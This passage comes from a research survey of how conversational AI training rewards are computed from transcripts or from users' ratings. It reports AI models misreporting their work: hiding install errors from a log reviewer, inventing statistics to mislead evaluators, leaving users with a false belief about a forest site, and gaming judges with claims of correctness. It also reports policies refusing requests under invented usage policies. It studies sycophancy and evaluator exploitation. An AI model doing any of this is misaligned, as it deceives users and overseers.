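# Rewards computed from a conversation's transcript and rewards that depend on the participant's mental state

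## How a rated conversation becomes a training reward

Developers of conversational AI systems such as ChatGPT and Claude train them partly by scoring what they write. They start with a language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict how a text continues, and tune it on examples of good answers. They then apply reinforcement learning, in which a system acts, receives a number called a reward, and changes so that actions with high rewards become more frequent. For a conversation, the reward can come from a rating by someone who read the exchange afterwards or by the person who took part in it. A participant's rating may depend on how the conversation affected their beliefs or mood.

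According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company gives the model a prompt, has it write responses, rates them, and updates the model to make higher-rated responses more likely and lower-rated ones less likely. The ratings combine several signals, including whether the responses are correct, whether they are safe, and whether users like them. The weight given to each signal affects how the finished model behaves.

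### One conversation, from first message to update

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of how people use Anthropic's assistant Claude, gives the example of a person deciding whether to support a local development project that would clear a forest. An assistant might lead this person to believe that the land is degraded scrubland when endangered species live there. We can imagine this as a chat in which the person asks what grows on the site and the assistant describes scrub of no particular value. The person then asks what the town would gain, and the assistant lists jobs and a new road. The person writes "thanks, that settles it", presses the thumbs-up button and leaves.

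The model being trained is called the policy. Given the conversation so far, it assigns probabilities to possible next messages. When asked about the site, the policy might give the scrubland answer most of the time and an accurate answer occasionally, and training changes those proportions. The transcript is the written record of the assistant's messages and the user's replies.

Jiang, Samanta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Iterative Policy Optimization* that a policy cannot produce a transcript alone, because something outside it has to reply after each of its messages. Reinforcement learning calls whatever lies outside the policy and responds to it the environment, which for a conversational system is the user. Jiang and colleagues write the exchange as $x_1, a_1, x_2, a_2, \dots$, where $x_t$ is (in the simplest case) a message from the user and $a_t$ is a message from the policy.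 When the policy produces $a_t$, it has only the history $s_t = (x_1, a_1, \dots, x_t)$ to work from.

Once there are scores, the update is mostly arithmetic. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, set out a widely used version, Group Relative Policy Optimization. The policy writes a group of $G$ alternative responses to the same conversation so far, each response $i$ receives a reward $r_i$, and the algorithm compares each reward with the group's average:

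$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{g=1}^{G} r_g$$

If four responses score 0.9, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2, the average is 0.5 and the differences from it, called advantages, are +0.4, 0, −0.1 and −0.3. The algorithm raises the probability of the first response and lowers that of the last two. Baldo and colleagues used groups of 16 responses, with 32 prompts per step and 200 steps, or roughly 100,000 scored responses per training run.

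The reward calculation doesn't account for why a response scored well. In one experiment, Baldo and colleagues trained a policy to write a counselor's next reply to a patient. The share of replies that opened with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%. The training score kept climbing, while results on a separate test of counseling quality fell from a peak of 3.69 to 3.37. Researchers call it reward hacking when a policy raises its score without getting better at the task, or while getting worse. The "Okay" openings were presumably unintended. They came with whatever the scoring rewarded, so it matters a lot where the score comes from.

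### Where the score comes from

Ratings traditionally come from paid annotators, who read a logged conversation and rate the last response or pick the better of two. A third-party annotator is anyone who rates a conversation from its record without having taken part in it. The term also covers language models, since developers often have a second model judge each response against a written list of criteria. For some tasks, an ordinary program can run tests on a piece of code or compare the answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution. A conversation can also end in a product that can be checked. In *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025), a model helped simulated users write documents, and part of the score measured how closely the final document matched an existing article.

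People cannot rate 100,000 responses in the middle of a training run. Developers therefore collect a smaller set of human ratings in advance and fit a reward model to them, that is, a learned function that predicts a rater's score and stands in for the rater during training. The usual recipe starts from pairs of responses to the same input $x$, of which a rater preferred one, $y^+$, to the other, $y^-$. The reward model assigns each response a number $r$, and the fitting procedure adjusts those numbers so that the formula

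$$P(y^+ \succ y^- \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big)$$

gives high probability to the choices raters really made. Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any difference into a probability. Equal scores mean a 50% chance that the rater prefers either response, and a lead of one point means about 73%. The counseling experiment used a reward model that rested on the judgments of clinical psychologists. The same mathematics would work just as well on the choices of patients, and the resulting model would then predict what patients like.

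Users are the remaining source. A person who had the conversation and also rates it is a participant rater, so the thumbs-up in the forest chat is a participant's rating. Paid staff can be participant raters as well as third-party raters. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes the training of Meta's character chatbots for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, which used paid annotators in two ways. Some received a complete conversation history and judged the final response. Others chatted with the character themselves and judged its responses after every turn. The second group were participants because any effect the chat had had on their mood or expectations by turn ten carried over into their rating of that turn.

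Paid participants still differ from ordinary users in that they don't bring a problem of their own to the conversation. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) object that conventional ratings come from annotators in unnatural scenarios and miss the goals and changing demands of people who want something from the conversation. They propose learning from users' conversations instead.

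### Scoring one message or a whole conversation

*Beyond Single-Turn* (2025), a survey of research on longer exchanges, reports that reinforcement learning for language models first succeeded by scoring single responses, and that researchers have since extended the methods to entire conversations. In the simplest arrangement, described in *Offline RL by Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning for Conversation Optimization* (2025), the policy and the environment take turns, and the policy receives a single reward at the end for the quality of the conversation.

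Scoring each response separately and scoring the whole conversation can favor different messages. Wu and colleagues give the example of a user who wants to write an engaging article. A policy scored on each response separately will draft an introduction and a conclusion when asked for them, but the article may be incoherent even if each draft is good. Asking whether the conclusion should keep the tone of the introduction scores low as a single response but improves the final text. *MultiScale Contextual Bandits for Long Term Objectives* (2025) describes an experiment in which one language model played the user and rated each turn, while another judged after five turns whether the user would be satisfied overall. Training on the turn-by-turn ratings alone could make the conversation as a whole worse, because it allowed harmful responses that looked acceptable individually.

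The number of turns over which training adds up the policy's reward is the horizon. Jiang and colleagues define the total that follows message $t$ as

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

up to the end of the conversation, where $\gamma$ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for somewhat less. In the forest chat, suppose the thumbs-up after the second message is worth 1 and there is no other reward. With a horizon of one turn, only the list of jobs and roads gets credit for it. With a horizon of two and $\gamma = 0.9$, the first message, the one that planted the false belief, earns 0.9. A long horizon lets training reinforce a message for what it makes possible later.

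A long horizon is awkward to implement because a user has to supply the later turns. Wu and colleagues had a language model play the user and continue the conversation for a few turns from each candidate response. They then used the average score of those continuations as the response's reward. In a test with 201 people, the resulting assistant raised user satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time users spent by 10.4%, so there are good reasons to want a long horizon that are unrelated to manipulation. Jiang and colleagues trained without simulated users. They logged real conversations under the current policy, fit a reward model to the totals $G_t$, and used it to score single messages by the reward likely to follow from them. They then deployed the new policy and collected the next batch. Nie and colleagues kept the horizon at one by taking fixed conversation histories from the logs and training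 only the final response.

A participant's rating can depend on more than the messages that get credit under a short horizon. In the forest chat, the thumb rating may be attached to the second message, but the person who gave it had also read and believed the first.

### The user's two roles

In training, a user who rates their own conversation both supplies the reward and acts as part of the environment. The user reads the policy's messages and reacts to them, and those reactions determine what the policy has to deal with next. *EAU* (2026), a paper on training agents that use software tools on a user's behalf, explicitly includes the (simulated) user in the environment's state, as one component alongside another for the tools. The agent's messages can change the user component much as commands change the tool component. The paper adds that an agent in this setting must "interact, negotiate,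 and even persuade the user".

When a mathematics checker supplies the reward, the student takes part in the conversation but doesn't score it. The checker compares the final answer with the same solution whether the student leaves the tutoring session flattered or confused. With a thumbs-up button, the same person does both jobs. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes this arrangement in Cursor's commercial coding assistant. The model's environment, they write, consists of the computer that executes its commands and the person who oversees it. They turn that person's responses into reward signals and can release a retrained version as often as every five hours.

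Other companies besides Cursor have also trained models on user feedback. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI stated that it uses signals such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down on ChatGPT's responses to teach its models. In a longer account, it disclosed that an April 2025 update had added a reward signal based on those thumbs. OpenAI withdrew the update within days because the model had become too eager to please, and it suspects that the new signal contributed. At Meta, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a model partly on predictions of which responses would receive a heart-shaped "Love" reaction. Nie and colleagues took a more cautious approach, using predictions of whether the user would give a thumbs-up or continue the conversation to help select examples for fine-tuning, but keeping both predictions out of reinforcement learning.

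The OpenAI and Meta systems used users' reactions as one of several signals, and Nie and colleagues still relied mainly on the preferences of trained annotators. Users' reactions are still an attractive signal. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) observe that they cost the provider nothing and that satisfied users are good for business. Training on them could also produce assistants that adapt to each person.

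Now score the forest chat twice. The participant gives it a thumbs-up, having received a clear answer and believed it. A third-party annotator who knows the site reads the same transcript and gives it a low mark. (An annotator who has never heard of the place may well be fooled too; reading from outside is no guarantee of accuracy.)

Something similar happens with real ratings. Sharma and colleagues sampled more than 500,000 interactions that Claude users had rated, and used a language model to search them for signs that the user had adopted false beliefs because of the assistant. Conversations with such signs received a thumbs-up more often than the average conversation. The model did not grade quality, and we don't know how the same users would have rated an accurate answer. Still, the result fits the simple explanation that people who adopt a false belief don't know it is false, and so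 don't rate the conversation lower.

Either score could serve as the reward. If the annotator's standards stay the same throughout training, the scrubland message can affect the annotator's score only through what appears in the transcript. If the participant supplies the reward, the message can also affect it by changing the participant before they rate. But a changed participant also writes different replies, which the annotator then reads, so changing the participant might affect the annotator's score too.

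## Rewards a fixed evaluator computes from the transcript

Write the transcript of a conversation as $\tau = (x_1, a_1, \dots, x_T, a_T)$, where the $x_t$ are the user's messages and the $a_t$ are the policy's. A transcript reward is a reward of the form

$$R = f(\tau)$$

where the scoring rule $f$ does not change during training. (When training scores single messages, $\tau$ runs up to and including the message in question.) By this definition, two conversations with the same transcript earn the same reward, even if one user went away well informed and the other deceived.

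Whatever applies such a rule, be it a program, a model or a person, is a fixed evaluator. It has to meet three conditions:

1. It applies the same rule to every conversation.
2. It uses no information about the conversation from outside the record.
3. It carries no memory from one record to the next.

### Which evaluators are fixed

A task-success checker, such as a program that runs tests on finished code, comes closest. The tests don't appear in the transcript, but they are part of $f$ because they were written before the conversation began and don't depend on who the user is. Using them therefore doesn't violate condition 2.

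A model that judges responses against a written list of criteria, or rubric, needs a little more care. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe the usual arrangement. Each criterion $k$ has a weight $w_k$, and the judge decides whether the response meets it ($g_k = 1$) or not ($g_k = 0$). If all the weights are positive, the reward is

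$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k\, g_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

A response that meets criteria with weights 3 and 1 but misses one with weight 2 scores 4/6, or about 0.67. Rubrics differ from prompt to prompt, so "the same rule" has to mean that the same prompt always comes with the same rubric. The judge may also give different verdicts on the same response, because language models choose their words partly at random. This matters little here because reinforcement learning raises the average reward, and the judge's average score for a given transcript is fixed. *RubricArmor* (2026) explains a training method called Rubric Dropout, which drops a random subset of the criteria at every step so that the policy never trains on the same rubric twice. The average score still stays fixed if the odds of dropping each criterion stay the same. A judge that starts each record with an empty context also has no memory of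 earlier records.

Paid annotators have mental states that can affect their scores. Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke (2024), in *Context Does Matter*, warn that people who label long dialogues message by message get tired, and they capped the number of tasks per person to limit learning. We can write an annotator's score as $f(\tau, m)$, where $\tau$ is the transcript and $m$ is the annotator's state when they open it. If transcripts arrive in random order, tiredness mostly adds noise. The problem is harder if the policy's own earlier transcripts change $m$, as when someone has read fifty confident answers and stops checking them, because one conversation then affects the reward for another. But the usual update doesn't credit a message with the score of a different conversation, so training has no direct way to reinforce this effect.

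An evaluator that developers retrain halfway through amounts to two rules, $f_1$ and then $f_2$. It fails the definition over the whole run and meets it within each half. The second rule may punish what the first rewarded, but the reward still depends on nothing except the transcript and the date. (Retraining on participants' ratings raises further questions.)

### The reader's beliefs

One could object that annotators have mental states too, and that the forest chat could mislead them as it misled the participant. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) point out in *RLHS* that the belief behind a rating depends on the interaction, and that the AI's output can influence that belief, whether the rater is the user or a separate evaluator.

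The objection is correct, but it doesn't change the form of the reward. Let $b_0$ be what the reader believes on opening the record. Each exchange updates that belief,

$$b_t = u(b_{t-1}, x_t, a_t)$$

and at the end the reader gives the score $g(b_T, \tau)$. If every reading starts from the same $b_0$, then the transcript determines $b_T$ completely, and $f(\tau) = g(b_T(\tau), \tau)$ is an ordinary function of the transcript. The belief is an intermediate result in the calculation. A pool of annotators with different starting beliefs works too, provided that their assignment to conversations is random and the pool stays the same, since the average score is then again fixed.

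So a transcript reward can favor a message for the belief it produces in the annotator who reads it. The user's belief affects the score only through the user's replies. If the user had privately disbelieved the scrubland message but typed the same replies, the annotator would have given the same score. Training therefore rewards the policy for shaping the transcript and the annotator's belief, but not for changing the user, unless that change leads the user to write replies that sway the annotator.

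### What the evaluator cannot see

It is easier to mislead readers who can't check what happened. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out a theory of this for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard name for training on human ratings or on a reward model fitted to them. In their model, a policy's actions lead to a course of events $s$ with true value $G(s)$, but the evaluator sees only a record $o$. The evaluator's belief function $B(s \mid o)$ gives the probability that the evaluator assigns to each course of events after seeing the record. The record's score is its expected value under that belief:

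$$f(o) = \sum_s B(s \mid o)\, G(s)$$

This is a transcript reward with $o$ in place of $\tau$. Condition 2 keeps the user's mental state out of the score, but it also excludes every fact the record omits.

Lang and colleagues illustrate the consequences with an assistant that has to install graphics drivers and then CUDA, a package that needs them. The evaluator reads only the log. Installing the drivers earns 1, a working CUDA adds 10, and a failed attempt subtracts 5. The assistant can also hide a failure from the log by switching off error messages. A hidden failure subtracts 6 instead of 5, because the evaluator would dislike the hiding. Suppose the CUDA installation works half the time, and an evaluator who finds nothing about CUDA in the log thinks it equally likely that the assistant never tried and that it hid a failure.

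The silent log then scores $\tfrac12 \cdot 1 + \tfrac12 \cdot (-5) = -2$, while a log that openly reports the failure scores $1 - 5 = -4$. Averaged over success and failure, the assistant's options look like this:

| Plan | True value | Value to the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Stop after the drivers | 1 | −2 |
| Install CUDA and log errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Install CUDA and hide errors | 3 | 4.5 |

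Training on the evaluator's scores selects the plan that hides errors, even though logging them is better. With these numbers, logging them scores higher only if the evaluator's suspicion of a silent log exceeds 5/6.

Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*. They define the overestimation error of a course of events as $\max(0, f(o) - G(s))$, the amount by which it looks better than it is. A policy shows deceptive inflation relative to a reference policy if its average overestimation error and average score are both higher. Hiding errors raises the overestimation from 0 to 1.5 and the score from 3.5 to 4.5.

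Too much suspicion causes a different problem, *overjustification*, in which the policy gives up true value to reduce the evaluator's underestimation. Suppose the installation now works only one time in ten, and the evaluator assigns a 90% probability to a hidden failure whenever the log doesn't mention the installation. The assistant should stop after the drivers, which is worth 1, but the evaluator scores that at −4.4. Attempting the installation openly is worth −2.5 and also scores −2.5, so training selects the harmful attempt because it avoids suspicion.

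The main theorem assumes that the same events always produce the same record. It compares a policy that gets the evaluator's highest score but isn't truly best with a truly best policy that doesn't also get the highest score. Relative to the second policy, the first must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The proof treats the evaluator as "stateless", which is essentially condition 3. It doesn't consider an AI that tells the evaluator what happened, as assistants do in conversation, but it could be extended to do so by counting the messages as part of the events.

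The exception is an evaluator that knows exactly which policy produced the record and reasons perfectly. Its average score would equal the average true value. But a fixed evaluator's expectations don't change when the policy does. Once training has settled on hiding errors, a silent log always means that something failed, yet the evaluator in our example still puts the chance of failure at 50%. Fixing the evaluator therefore doesn't prevent deception, and can make it easier to sustain.

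In *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) respond by retraining part of the evaluator. They train a monitor alongside the agent to expose deception, and a fixed verifier checks what the monitor flags before it counts as a penalty. On role-playing tasks, the method reduced deception 26.0% more effectively than the strongest alternative. Some of the gain may come from the monitor's access to the agent's full sequence of actions.

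People can also misjudge what they see in full. An evaluator may have every line of a proof and still be unable to tell whether it is correct. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) find it unrealistic that evaluators assign probabilities to whole courses of events, so they model beliefs about features instead, such as whether a proof is correct.

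### Misleading human evaluators

The best-known experiment on this is in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). The researchers trained one model to answer questions about long stories and another to write programs. The first model chose between two answers and argued for its choice. People then judged outputs from before and after training, without knowing which was which. For the stories, 35 evaluators had three minutes per question and could consult the text. For the programs, ten students had ten minutes and could run their own tests. Each evaluator saw a question only once, so they couldn't rely on memories of judging it before.

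None of these evaluators supplied the training reward. The story model's reward came from one of two reward models, one trained on human judgments of similar arguments and the other on general chat preferences. The programming model received a reward for passing the two easiest tests.

| Training reward | Rise in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
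| Stories, judgments of arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Stories, chat preferences | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. The trained story model invented more convincing evidence, including statistics. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the evaluators' own tests. In one case its program passed every test the evaluators wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests, compared with 58.3% for the earlier model's program.

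It is doubtful how far this result applies to ordinary training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* that bugs may account for much of it. The reward models never received the stories, and the policy received versions so shortened that 86–88% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer. When Chandna and colleagues gave both models the full text and switched to a newer policy model, training against the chat-preference reward raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They did not repeat the human study, the programming experiment or the experiment with the other reward model. Wen and colleagues replied that limited information was part of the design, since real evaluators can't check everything either.

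The critics seem to me to have the stronger case about standard training, but their fix fits the theory rather well. A reward model without the story can only reward arguments for sounding right, and a policy without the story can do little more than produce such arguments. When the story was restored, being correct became the easier way to earn a high reward.

Later work suggests the same effect but does not settle how large it is. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF raised the share of responses with a perfect evaluator rating to more than 80%, and misleading language also increased. On a test of political neutrality, for example, weasel words rose by about 9.8%. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) involved no training, but it shows what a policy could exploit. People judged answers from an AI that was right half the time. The share of accepted answers that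 were wrong was especially high when people read explanations that argued only for the answer, and lowest when the explanations gave points for and against it.

### Misleading model judges

Model judges now supply many training rewards, and policies learn to mislead them too. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models a judge's score as the sum of true quality, a bias that depends on the response, and noise. Under this model, reward hacking occurs when the bias grows but true quality does not.

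A policy can exploit a judge's bias only if the bias varies between responses. A judge that scores every response half a point too high gives the policy nothing to exploit. For this reason, *Rubric Dropout* (2026) measures hacking by grading each response with both the training judge and a stronger one, then checking whether the two scores diverge during training, which a constant bias in either judge can't cause.

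Mahmoud and colleagues tracked the criteria that a policy's training judge newly marked as satisfied as training progressed. With a weak judge and medical questions, three stronger judges unanimously rejected 39% of these new credits early in training and 65% by the end. With a strong training judge, the unanimous rejection rate stayed between 15% and 21%. A common error was to give credit for a claim that the judge had inferred but the response never made.

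Some judges reward a response for its claims about itself. *OPD Before RL* (2026) reports that responses received high scores simply by claiming to be correct, and it addresses this by requiring the judge to quote supporting text. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), Liu, Yu and colleagues trained policies against judges that reason before they score. The policies learned to refuse a request, invent a usage policy that prohibited it, and add an assessment calling the refusal appropriate. This strategy also earned high scores from judges that had not supplied the training reward.

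A careful judge doesn't help if the rubric leaves something out. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), training on rubrics for clinical consultations raised coverage of the required content by 5 points and lowered the appropriateness of the answers by 28 points. Mahmoud and colleagues found that, even after training with the strong judge, judges with a rubric preferred the trained model, while judges without one preferred the original.

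Mahmoud et al. and Liu et al. both scored single responses to stored prompts. In both studies, the policy learned to exploit the evaluator even though there was no live user whose beliefs it could have changed.

### Which part of the record the evaluator sees

Developers also decide how much of the transcript to show the evaluator. If $w(\tau)$ is the visible part, the reward is $f(w(\tau))$, so changing $w$ can change a conversation's score even if the transcript stays the same.

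Siro and colleagues had crowdworkers rate responses from 40 conversations in which one person recommended films to another. The crowdworkers saw none, some or all of the messages before each response. Those who saw none rated more responses as relevant, apparently because they had no grounds for objecting. Agreement between crowdworkers, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, rose from 0.53 without context to 0.70 with all of it. A policy trained on the ratings made without context would presumably get little reward for using what the user had asked for earlier.

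Ratings of usefulness, for which the annotators also saw the user's next message, showed a different pattern. Agreement was 0.64 without earlier context, 0.68 with some and 0.56 with all of it, and the labels given with no context and with full context matched in only 14.63% of cases. The exact figures are uncertain because there were so few conversations, but the source of the disagreement is clear enough. Sometimes the history showed that the recommender was repeating a film, which counted against the response, but the user then said they would watch it, which counted in its favor.

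## Ratings that depend on the participant's beliefs, mood and expectations

Private doubts about the scrubland answer wouldn't change a fixed evaluator's score, but they would probably keep the person in the forest chat from pressing the thumbs-up button. When the participant supplies the reward, it has the form

$$R = g(\tau, m)$$

where $m$ is now the participant's mental state at the moment of rating, meaning their beliefs, their mood and what they expected of the assistant. It is a participant-state reward if there is at least one transcript $\tau$ and a pair of mental states $m$ and $m'$ for which

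$$g(\tau, m) \neq g(\tau, m')$$

To test whether a rating meets the definition, one can hold the transcript fixed, vary the participant's state, and check whether the rating changes. In the forest chat, the participant gives a thumbs-up if they believe the assistant and doesn't if they doubt it, so the thumb rating is a participant-state reward. A tired annotator may also score the same transcript differently on Monday and Friday, but that variation doesn't count because the annotator never talked to the policy and so isn't the participant.

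This test is hard to run exactly because nobody can take the same person through the same conversation twice in different states of mind. Researchers instead vary the state between people by giving randomly chosen groups different descriptions of one system, then compare the average ratings. The transcript is the same for everyone if participants only read a fixed text, but in a conversation, someone who expects little may write differently and get different answers, so the transcripts differ. Most of the experiments below have this weakness.

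### Expectations

Psychologists have two theories of how expectations affect judgments, and they make opposite predictions. According to contrast theory, people judge the gap between what they expected and what they got. According to assimilation theory, people see what they expect to see. Let $q$ be how good a conversation would seem to someone with no expectations, and $e$ the quality a participant expects. A simple way to write the two theories is

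$$R_{\text{contrast}} = q + c\,(q - e), \qquad R_{\text{assimilation}} = (1-a)\,q + a\,e$$

where $c$ is positive and $a$ lies between 0 and 1. Take a five-point scale with $q = 4$, $c = 0.5$ and $a = 0.25$. If the participant's expectation drops from 5 to 3, the rating rises from 3.5 to 4.5 under contrast theory and falls from 4.25 to 3.75 under assimilation theory.

*Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration* (Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues, 2020) tests the theories against each other. In the main experiment, 140 American crowdworkers planned a trip from Montreal by chatting with what they believed was a bot. Trained customer-support workers actually typed the answers, using a database of hotels and flights. Before the chat, participants read that the bot was modeled after a "toddler", an "inexperienced teenager", a "shrewd travel executive" or a "trained professional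 travel assistant", except for a control group that read no such description. The support workers didn't know what each participant had read.

| Average rating, 1–5 | Toddler or teenager | Executive or professional |
|---|---|---|
| Expected usability before the chat | 2.41 | 3.10 |
| Usability after the chat | 4.02 | 3.58 |
| Intention to keep using the bot | 4.25 | 3.42 |

The people who had expected less competence gave higher ratings afterwards, as contrast theory predicts. A policy could therefore raise its ratings in this setting by opening with modest remarks about its abilities, and the effect would presumably be the same whether or not the modesty was honest. Advertisers have the opposite incentive, because Khadpe and colleagues found in another experiment that people who had not yet used the system were more drawn to descriptions that suggested competence and warmth.

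Expectations about an AI's motives seem to work the other way. In *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness* (2023), Pataranutaporn, Liu, Finn and their colleagues told one group of people that a mental health chatbot had no motives, another that it cared about them, and a third that it meant to manipulate them. According to MIT News' *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?*, the 310 participants then chatted for about half an hour to decide whether they would recommend the bot to a friend. Half of each group talked to a bot based on GPT-3, an early large language model, and the other half talked to ELIZA, a rule-based program from the 1960s.

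Among the 160 people who talked to GPT-3, average trust on a seven-point scale was 5.13 for those told the bot was caring, 4.59 for those told it had no motives and 3.81 for those told it was manipulative, according to the supplement by Pataranutaporn and colleagues. Their ratings of its mental health advice were 4.52, 3.65 and 3.58, respectively. Higher expectations led to higher ratings, as assimilation theory predicts. With ELIZA, trust averaged about 2 in every group and the descriptions made no significant difference to ratings, probably because the bot's replies were too poor.

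All groups used the same chatbot, but their transcripts differed. MIT News reports that people who believed the bot cared wrote to it more warmly and got warmer answers, while the conversations of people who suspected it of manipulation became more negative. Some of the difference in ratings may therefore come from better conversations rather than directly from the participants' beliefs.

A more recent experiment casts doubt on whether lowering expectations of competence generally raises ratings. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) had 162 people work on three tasks with one of six GPT and Claude models. An introductory page presented the model accurately, as a stronger model from the same family, or as a weaker one. Before the tasks, participants who read the inflated description rated the model's intelligence at 5.46 out of 7, and those who read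 the deflated one rated it at 4.79. After the tasks, the first group lowered its ratings and the second raised them, but the gap did not close completely.

The revisions fit contrast theory, and the final ratings fit assimilation theory. A training reward would be the final rating, so underselling the model would have lowered the reward. The undersold group gave lower final ratings even though it had better models on average, because a false description could only undersell a top model and only oversell a bottom one. Morabito and colleagues also found that whether the model had met people's expectations and how much confidence they had gained in working with it predicted how their impressions changed, but the quality of what they produced did not.

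Expectations don't always carry over into ratings. In *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes*, von Felten, Müller and Schöning (2026) gave 28 students an ordinary computer mouse and falsely told them in two of three rounds that AI was assisting it. The students expected to perform better in those rounds, but afterwards they didn't rate the mouse as more usable or the work as lighter. The sample was too small to rule out modest effects, and people can feel directly how well a mouse works, while the quality of advice is harder to judge.

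The reason the direction differs between studies isn't settled. The size of the surprise may matter, because the "toddler" in the travel experiment performed like a trained professional, whereas an undersold Claude model was only a generation or two better than its description. Beliefs about motives may also be harder to change than beliefs about competence, because half an hour of chat reveals little about motives. Whatever the reason, training reinforces whichever adjustment of expectations earns higher ratings from the users who rate the model.

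### Beliefs

Participants rate what they believe an assistant has done. If you think it has booked your flight, you will rate it as though it had, at least until you reach the airport. Suppose a participant would give a success 5 and a failure 1, and assigns probability $p$ to success. A rating that averages the two is

$$R = 5p + 1\,(1-p) = 1 + 4p$$

An assistant that has failed at a task can raise $p$ from 0.2 to 0.9 by confidently reporting success. The rating then rises from 1.8 to 4.6 because the user falsely believes the task succeeded, although the assistant has done nothing more for them.

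Such beliefs are harder to expose when the task is to give advice. People who ask about a quarrel with a friend often want an impartial view, and they can't easily check whether they got one. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied the effects of sycophancy, where an AI simply takes the user's side. They asked 800 people to discuss a real conflict from their own lives with an AI over eight rounds. Half talked to a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o instructed to treat their actions as reasonable and justified, and the other half talked to a version instructed to treat their actions as unreasonable and unjustified.

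Afterwards, participants answered questions on seven-point scales. Those who had talked to the approving version rated themselves 1.04 points more in the right and were 0.49 points less willing to apologize, make amends or change their behavior. They also rated the quality of the responses 0.46 points higher and said they were more likely to use the AI again. Cheng and colleagues found that participants described the approving AI as objective or fair about as often as the disapproving one. Some participants evidently thought they had received an honest assessment, even though the researchers had chosen the AI's verdict before the conversation began.

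The AI that left people more convinced they were right also got higher ratings, which resembles the pattern in the thumbs-up data from Claude users. This doesn't show that the changed conviction caused the higher ratings. The two groups read different messages, and people may enjoy agreement whether or not it changes their minds. The experiment also had no neutral version, because people tended to read neutral responses as approval. Disapproval may therefore have lowered the ratings as much as approval raised them.

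The final version of the study, under the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), includes an experiment that comes closer to the fixed-transcript test. Its 801 participants each imagined themselves in one of four dilemmas from an online forum whose members had judged the poster to be in the wrong. They then read a reply that approved or disapproved of what they had done. Some were told that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had, but both groups read the same texts, all written by an AI. Participants who believed that the author was human rated the reply's quality 0.64 points higher and their trust in the author's morals 1.09 points higher.

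Here, ratings of the same reply changed with participants' beliefs about who wrote it. But those beliefs were not about whether the reply was any good, and the participants were imagining someone else's problem. A direct test of the flight example would show everyone the same conversation, convince half of them that the booking had gone through, and compare the two groups' ratings.

Labeling a reply as AI-written had no significant effect on how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. People rated an approving reply lower when they thought an AI had written it, but it swayed them about as much. A low rating therefore doesn't show that a conversation left a person's beliefs unchanged.

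### Mood

Mood plausibly affects ratings, since someone in a good mood may judge a conversation more favorably. If so, a policy could raise its rating by cheering the participant up, whether or not it solves their problem. The evidence for an effect of mood is weaker than the evidence for effects of expectations or beliefs, and most of it is correlational.

The most direct figures come from Tartan, a chatbot that a Carnegie Mellon team entered in Amazon's 2018 competition for conversational systems. The bot began by asking users how they were. Larionov, Kaden and colleagues (2018) report in *Tartan* that users who said they were feeling great rated their conversations, on average, more than 1.4 points higher on a scale from 1 to 5 than users who said they were unhappy. But the team did not assign the moods, and people who tell a machine they feel great may also give high ratings generally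 or have had easier conversations.

How a conversation ends also seems to affect its rating. Users often had trouble getting Tartan to stop, so the team added a script that asked whether the user wanted to leave and then said a friendly goodbye. Conversations that ended with this script had ratings 11% higher than those that Amazon's software cut off immediately. Larionov and colleagues saw no other difference between the two groups and thought that the pleasant ending improved users' impression of the whole conversation. However, users were not assigned to the groups at random, because their own words determined which ending they got. The goodbye is also part of the transcript, so a third-party annotator might have liked it too.

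*Mining the Minds of Customers from Online Chat Logs* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2015) provides similar evidence from human customer service. Across more than 170,000 chats, the mood expressed in a chat predicted satisfaction better than its length, the time of day or the response time. Cheerful customers may be easier to satisfy, or good service may equally make customers cheerful, in which case mood predicts satisfaction only because it reflects the quality of the service.

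None of these studies can separate the explanations. An experiment could do so by randomly putting people in a good or bad mood, for instance with a short film, and then having them all rate a conversation with the same text.

### Passing and lasting changes

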